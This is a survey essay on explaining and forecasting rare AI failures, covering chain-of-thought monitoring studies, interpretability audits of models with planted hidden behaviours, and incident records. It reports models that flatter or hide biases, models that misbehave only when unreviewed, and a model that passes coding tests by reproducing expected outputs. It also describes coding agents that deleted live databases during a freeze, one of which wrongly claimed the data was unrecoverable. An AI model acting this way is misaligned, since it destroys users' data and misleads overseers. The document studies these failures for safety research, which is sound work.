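*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option B and find a good argument for it. The written argument could then be a real cause of the answer, even though the text doesn't mention the professor's opinion. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

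The objection is reasonable as a point about what "faithful" should mean, but it matters less for predicting failures. If the model would have chosen C without the professor's opinion, a reader needs to know about the opinion to predict what the model will do when the professor is wrong, even if the written argument is sincere.

### Reading the reasoning while a model works

Reasoning text has a practical advantage over the explanations the engineer collected for the dam, because nobody has to choose the right input in advance. A monitoring program can read the text for every request as it comes in, including the one in a million that causes a failure. This works only if the text reveals the problem and the program recognizes it.

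Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether AI judges could recognize incorrect analyses of computer security problems. Three judges received a piece of code, a model's reasoning about whether it was vulnerable, the model's final answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, the judges' combined rating matched the human label in 42% of cases, while rating every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across three models, the judges rated only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

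In one of their mistakes, the judges unanimously accepted a model's claim that a null character in a string would make the program write past the end of its memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, and the error was visible in the model's reasoning. Two human experts agreed with each other considerably more than the judges agreed with either of them. As with the asthma rule, the reader's knowledge mattered as much as the explanation. The test was small, with at most 59 analyses per model, and it covered a subject in which mistakes are hard to spot.

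Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed. A simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity did not isolate a compact cause for the change, although one may exist.

### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

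Nobody knows what causes most of a model's behavior, so researchers usually can't check an explanation directly, but they can check whether it makes correct predictions. For example, if a particular word in the prompt caused an error, changing that word should remove the error. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that runs such tests on behavior that arises in ordinary use.

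One of their examples concerns a short function in a user's program:

$$\text{randomNum}(max, min)=\lfloor \text{random}\times max\rfloor+min.$$

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets round down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, giving a result from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9, or made an equivalent mistake, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' system renamed *max* and *min* to *a* and *b*, which did not change what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

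The names had evidently misled the model. If poor arithmetic had caused the error, renaming the inputs would have made no difference. Someone who saw only the original answer might still have blamed arithmetic.

CHIVE finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of which come from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behavior. An AI agent then tries about 10 to 15 edits to each prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs with each edit. Karvonen and colleagues used these results to write claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the cases in between.

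### Three tools that read a model's activations

The researchers then used these claims to test interpretability tools. An AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
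- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each of which has a short verbal label.

If a tool explains the behavior, the agent should make better predictions with it. The table gives the AUC (here, how well the agent's ratings separate true claims from false ones) for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

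| Agent making the predictions | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro's considerably worse. The researchers got the same result for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the instructions and settings.

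The tools usually revealed both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but not the connection between them. Of 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection for only three. For example, an agent might learn that the model was processing a streamer's name without learning where the name came from.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the agent had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned toward the right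 answer.

### What this test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues point out that these particular questions can be answered without a tool, because anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. They use the test as a proxy for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. They also excluded tools that change a model's activations, since using one would come close to editing the prompt and observing the result. The results therefore don't cover all interpretability methods.

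The behavior also had to appear in at least 30% of responses to a prompt. A failure that occurs in one response in 10,000 has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 30, so CHIVE would almost never find it. The prompts could still be unusual. The error about *randomNum* was frequent on one prompt, but few users will send that prompt. CHIVE therefore tests how well a tool explains a failure after someone has found an input that triggers it, not whether the tool would have led anyone to that input.

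The same records can be used to train a model to predict its own behavior. After training on tens of thousands of results, Qwen3-8B became much better at predicting how edits would affect its responses. But a Llama model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's responses equally well. This suggests that Qwen improved by learning from records of its past behavior, not through any special access to its own reasons.

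### An investigator looking for planted behavior

Finding a problem is harder than explaining one that is already known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 language models, four for each of 14 planted behaviors. The behaviors included flattering every user, quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models rarely disclosed their planted behavior when asked.

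An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then listed ten guesses about the model's behavior. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for every combination of model and tool, and counted an investigation as successful if any of the guesses was right.

| Additional tool | Successful investigations |
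|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

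In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of replying in a chat. This technique made no difference when the agent had to write its own prompts, but it raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points when a second model supplied varied prompts. Part of the gain came from agents using the technique at all, since those that had to write their own prompts never tried it in two-thirds of their investigations. Even so, a larger and more varied supply of inputs helped most.

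Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of 14 models. The rate stayed at about 34% in a second group and fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the other two. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which group a new model resembled.

These tools helped most when they suggested what to ask. One model was biased against AI regulation but showed it only in discussions of specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 investigations. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the agent found the bias in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, it found the bias in 14. With two of the prompt-writing tools, which don't read activations, it found the bias in 15 each.

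The model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers came closest to an edge case, because an ordinary test conversation would not involve one of them. No tool that used activations helped. When the agent had the model generate the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. This worked because the training data for the planted behavior had included such users. If developers caused a failure by accident, the model might not generate users who reveal what triggers it.

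Agents also failed to follow up on good evidence. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote programs that just reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such evidence better, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was a relatively small model.

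### Audits in which the tools did help

Other experiments have been more favorable to interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which human teams had to find out what was wrong with a model. Three of the four teams discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of tools they tested had clearly helped in earlier games where a behavior was planted in the model.

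Researchers suggest that planted behavior is easier to detect because it looks out of place in the activations. In one game, where a model had been trained to keep a word secret, an auditor could examine the activations just as the model began its reply and look for a concept that nobody had mentioned. In *randomNum*, the cause was already in the prompt, so there was nothing out of place for the tools to find.

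Such traces would be most useful for rare failures if they also appeared on inputs that don't trigger the failure, and AuditBench offers some evidence that they can. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the sparse autoencoder to activations from 50 generic prompts, yet it revealed features related to AI regulation in a model that showed its bias only when discussing specific laws. Similarly, a classifier could recognize models with a planted shortcut from saliency maps of unmarked images. But rare failures that arise naturally may leave traces that are harder to read.

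Some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting causes that people wouldn't have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behavior. They described each behavior to two older models and asked for possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the first three guesses. The tool wasn't needed to come up with these causes, though it may still have helped confirm them.

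### Finding hidden behavior without its trigger

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect behavior that appears only in situations an auditor hasn't anticipated. They briefly trained the model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, adjusting only a small share of its trainable weights, typically 3 to 25%. They hypothesized that a model that already has the behavior in some situation would adopt it more readily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

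To measure this, they give the model a score $e$ for how strongly it shows the behavior after training. They then divide the score after adjusting a share $p$ of the weights by the score after adjusting all of them:

$$R=\frac{e(\text{model trained with share }p)}{e(\text{model trained with all weights})}.$$

A value near 1 means that the limited training was almost as effective as full training. The choice of $p$ matters because no model learns the behavior when $p$ is too small and every model learns it when $p$ is too large.

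The first test used five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their responses. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a control model without the hidden behavior. Kane and colleagues tried ten standard techniques for exposing hidden behavior, with 100 responses per model for each technique, and none distinguished the models from their controls. Limited training on 5% of the weights distinguished all five models from their controls, even though the training examples never mentioned the lack of review.

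An auditor of a new model may not have a control model, so the researchers also compared different behaviors within the same model. Four of the five models picked up their own hidden behavior much more readily than the other behaviors. The exception was the model whose hidden behavior was leaving long tasks unfinished.

The method also worked on seven of the AuditBench behaviors, using examples related but not identical to each behavior. The researchers chose those models partly because they showed their planted behavior clearly, which may have made the test easier.

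The most encouraging results involved behavior that nobody had planted. Other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues adjusted 5% of the trainable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for both other behaviors. Their method also distinguished Gemma-3-27B, which can express apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, from two models that don't.

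These successes depended on controlled conditions. The auditor has to suspect a particular behavior, prepare examples of it (200 to 450 in most of these experiments), and have other models or behaviors for comparison. For the dam, the auditor would have to suspect that the controller sometimes opens the gates when it shouldn't, but unlike a tester who needs the exact trigger, wouldn't have to guess that this takes a gale during a drought. The method can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't measure how often the trigger will occur in use.

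The planted behaviors also had fairly broad triggers, since many wordings could indicate that nobody would review a response. A failure that depends on one unusual phrase might be harder to detect with this method. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit, so their work does not show whether it would be practical for one.

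## Failures recorded in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers caused the failures or went looking for them. The failures in this section came to light because systems went wrong while people were using them. They involve a fleet of driverless taxis, a self-driving test car, a hospital warning tool and AI coding agents. None of the investigations checked whether explanations of earlier decisions would have given a warning, so this section's answers to that question are judgments.

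### Waymo's gates, chains and construction zones

Waymo checks each new version of its driving software against safety criteria before release. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company tested over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads before offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

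Waymo's cars sometimes hit chains and gates across the road because of how the software detected them or responded to them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mentions 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem when NHTSA began asking about it in May 2024. It updated the software across its whole fleet by the end of that year, so none of the 1,212 recalled vehicles still used the old version when Waymo issued the recall in May 2025.

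The freeway failures were harder to fix. On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to software that failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, a passenger describes a car driving through the cones and then speeding up while a highway patrol car pursued it.

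Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software, and by June 29 it had updated every driverless car. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. A Waymo spokesperson said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

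These failures came in clusters. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a ramp closure that confuses one car can confuse every car that arrives that night. If one of five human drivers misses the sign for a closed ramp, the other four will probably still see it. Repeated Waymo trips past the same set of cones are therefore far from independent tests.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the freeway ban alongside the company's overall record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of the roughly 1,020 expected for human drivers.

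This record is consistent with the freeway failures because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a freeway comparison. The comparison also counts only injury crashes, so it leaves out drives through construction zones that injured nobody. Even if drives through those zones had caused ten injury crashes and Waymo had included them, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. The average combines very different results, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer when one vehicle ran into the back of another.

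Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the record partly describes a system that no longer exists. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison. Both points are reasonable. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have prevented injuries on city streets, but much weaker evidence about what a particular update does at a closed ramp.

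Other failures appeared as the service grew. Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in violation of Texas and Austin law. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Waymo limited driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

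Explanations of ordinary freeway driving would probably not have revealed the construction problem, since an open road has no cones for the software to rank against another hazard. A global explanation of how the software ranks hazards might have revealed it, if an engineer had thought to compare cones with, say, a car braking ahead. But Waymo had a dozen recorded failures to study by late May and identified two causes. This did not prevent another failure of the same general kind in November, when its cars entered a closure.

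### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The Uber car was a prototype with a safety operator behind the wheel, so it had not passed any test for driving alone. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber, so the record gave little cause for alarm. The unusual input was a person with a bicycle crossing in the dark where there was no crosswalk.

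The car was traveling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and driving along the next lane |
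| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software might not have predicted her path correctly even if it had.

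The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then took no action for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked hard, at 7 meters per second squared, as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 miles an hour. If it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, it could have stopped in time.

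Investigators also found that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, and that operator was watching a video on a phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing anywhere, and it removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software began braking more than four seconds before impact.

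Explaining the car's earlier decisions one at a time would probably not have exposed the defect. An explanation of why the car stopped for someone at a crosswalk, for example, would have been correct and reassuring. Reading the software's design would have worked much better. The missing case and the one-second delay were engineers' choices, and someone who listed the pedestrian movements the software could predict would have seen that crossing outside a crosswalk was not among them. The asthma rule for pneumonia patients was discovered in much the same way.

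### The Epic sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a tool that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool, which Epic had developed on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

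*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63. The patients were ordinary, but the hospital had contributed no data to Epic's figures, so this was a case of the domain generalization that WILDS measures.

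The researchers also calculated the effect of alerting staff at a score of 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

Epic's sepsis tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have it. Doctors promptly gave antibiotics anyway to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, so the tool might have helped only those 183. Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the tool to their own patients before using it. That is good practice, but in saying so Epic also conceded that the advertised accuracy did not predict how well the tool would work at a new hospital.

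Later work suggests one reason for the gap. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the tool's AUC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they used only scores from before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of the tool's apparent skill therefore came from information doctors had already produced, for instance by ordering tests.

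Epic overhauled the tool in 2022, the health news site STAT reported. The new version relies less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the tool on their own data before using it. The Michigan figures apply only to the original version.

Explanations would have been more likely to help in this case than in the other three. The original tool was a form of logistic regression, so it had a readable weight for each input. A doctor who saw that an order for antibiotics raised a patient's risk score would probably have realized that a colleague already suspected an infection. But the weights would not have shown that the tool missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan, because finding that required comparing its scores with what happened to the patients.

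### Coding agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building a business application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. The agent had produced working features for more than a week. Coding benchmarks of the time, such as SWE-bench, tested whether an agent's changes to a program passed software tests, but they contained no live customer records that an agent could destroy.

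Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a database query that returned no results, then ran a command that wiped the live database. Lemkin posted screenshots showing that the database had held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit's ordinary rollback feature recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

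When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That describes how a person might make such a mistake, but it is poor evidence of what happened inside the model. The experiments on reasoning text found that the text often omits what actually changed a model's answer, and an account written after the event has even less connection to the computation it describes.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in early 2026 by Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, describes a similar accident in more detail. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without copying this file, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing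 and began to create duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive containing the old state file. The agent loaded that file and proposed running Terraform's "destroy" command, reasoning that Terraform had created the servers and so could remove them most cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. But the old file listed the live platform, so the command deleted the database, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found another copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev took responsibility for relying too much on the agent and now reviews every destructive command personally.

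Here a person read an explanation before the failure, and it didn't help. The agent's reason for using Terraform was sensible as a general rule, but the danger came from which servers were on the list. A printed list of what the command would delete would have been far more useful than a reason for choosing the command. In both cases, explanations of earlier successful edits would almost certainly have revealed nothing, because neither a freeze with an empty query nor a swapped state file had come up before.

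### Unforeseen inputs and missing tests

Few of these failures came from unforeseeable inputs. The sepsis tool failed on ordinary inputs, and a hospital could have found its weakness cheaply by running it on old records. At Michigan's rate, 1,000 past stays would include about 66 cases of sepsis. A tool that caught 80% of them would flag about 53, while one that caught 33% would flag about 22. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

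Uber could likewise have sent a dummy with a bicycle across a test track at night. School buses are a daily sight in Austin, so ordinary testing there should have exposed that fault too. Construction zones are equally familiar, though engineers may not have tested cones next to another hazard. By November 2026 Waymo no longer had that excuse, because its cars were repeating a type of failure that the regulator's files already described and the company had tried to fix.

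The deletions by coding agents come closest to failures caused by unanticipated inputs. It would be hard to write a test in advance for the combination of a new laptop, a missing state file and an archive containing the old state file. But the loss of data was easy to anticipate, and an engineer can prevent it without guessing what will trigger it. Like the pharmacy's dose limit, a database that blocks deletion commands from an agent protects against all of these sequences.

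Public accounts of failures can make unforeseen inputs seem less important than they are. Investigators describe a failure after they know its cause, and almost any cause sounds obvious when put in a broad enough category, such as "pedestrian outside a crosswalk". Before the crash, that category was one of thousands that a tester might have tried. Failures with strange causes may also be harder to diagnose, and so less likely to receive a clear public account.

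### What incident records can and cannot show

An incident record can prove that a failure is possible, but estimating how often the failure happens is much harder. A single record of a car in a closed lane refutes the claim that its software always avoids closures, however many miles the software has driven.

Reporting of these failures is selective. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the regulator, but not cases where a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. The freeway failures became public through a recall, passengers, a widely shared video and a state agency. Accounts of coding agents that delete data come mostly from owners who choose to publish them, so the public doesn't learn of a deletion if the company quietly restores a backup.

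Many records also omit how much the system was used, so a failure rate can't be calculated. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to include involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, but could not calculate a rate for either company because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage alongside its crash comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the dozen or so incursions in spring 2026 amount to one per ten thousand freeway miles or one per million. Nobody publishes the number of sessions in which a coding agent could have deleted live data.

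Even a complete crash count needs cleaning before it can be compared with human driving. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate reports, as well as incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. It judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have reported them to the police. Counting all 736 would have made the cars look more than four times as dangerous.

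Human crash records, by contrast, omit many crashes because people don't report them. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Its injury crash rate would still be lower than that of human drivers, and its reduction in crashes in which an airbag deployed is also 82%, without any such correction.

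The cause of a failure is often open to dispute. The NTSB gave the Uber operator's inattention as the probable cause of Herzberg's death, with Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. In a database with room for only one cause, the crash would be filed under human error, and a search for software failures would miss it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager who opened the door of a Waymo car moving at 35 miles an hour and got out. The car braked hard but still rolled over the teenager's foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The teenager caused the first part of the accident, but the long wait is harder to blame on anyone except the people who designed the car's response.

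## Methods for forecasting rare failures and how their forecasts fared

Incident records exist only after a system has failed, and they seldom show how often a failure occurs. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate failure rates before a model is released, including rates too low for an ordinary test to measure. Most of this work is on language models.

### Extrapolating from near misses

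A language model usually generates text partly at random, so a request that it nearly always declines may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a specified bad output. This probability distinguishes a query that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in a trillion, even if both passed an ordinary test, which records only pass or fail.

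Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the riskiest queries. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ queries. The relation is

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the kind of query. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, which is easy to fit:

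1. Draw test queries at random from the same source as the users' queries, and measure each one's elicitation probability $p$.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 900 queries, these shares are 1/900, 2/900 and so on.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of the shares.
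5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1/90,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest $10^{-4}$. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% shrank the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The relation predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1 in 60.

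To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of those misses must have involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

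These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

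The method assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this by testing on past queries, but attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it. The largest extrapolation was only a thousandfold, while popular models receive billions of queries. The ten riskiest test queries also cannot be used to predict a failure whose cause is separate from theirs. For example, if one query in a million contains a phrase that triggers a failure, and similar queries without the phrase never fail, the fitted line will not reflect that failure.

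### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured elicitation probabilities by brute force. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first collected one response to each request by taking the model's most likely word at every step, and then collected 10,000 responses with the usual randomness. Another language model judged which of these were harmful.

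| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single try | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when tested on single responses, as is usual, but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 responses.

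Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make them. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. False alarms seem to have been much rarer than that, at least for Olmo-3-7B's responses, because a rate of 1 in 50,000 would account for that model's entire 17.9%.

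Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. The resulting estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The same approach worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions.

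The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to the same request worded differently. Estimates for many wordings were more useful. The researchers could reliably predict the highest probability among 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%, though both groups came from the same source.

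The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning first. Newer work tries to estimate the probability of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) searched for changes to the weights that make a chosen event common. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written responses that look likely to end in the rare event.

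### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

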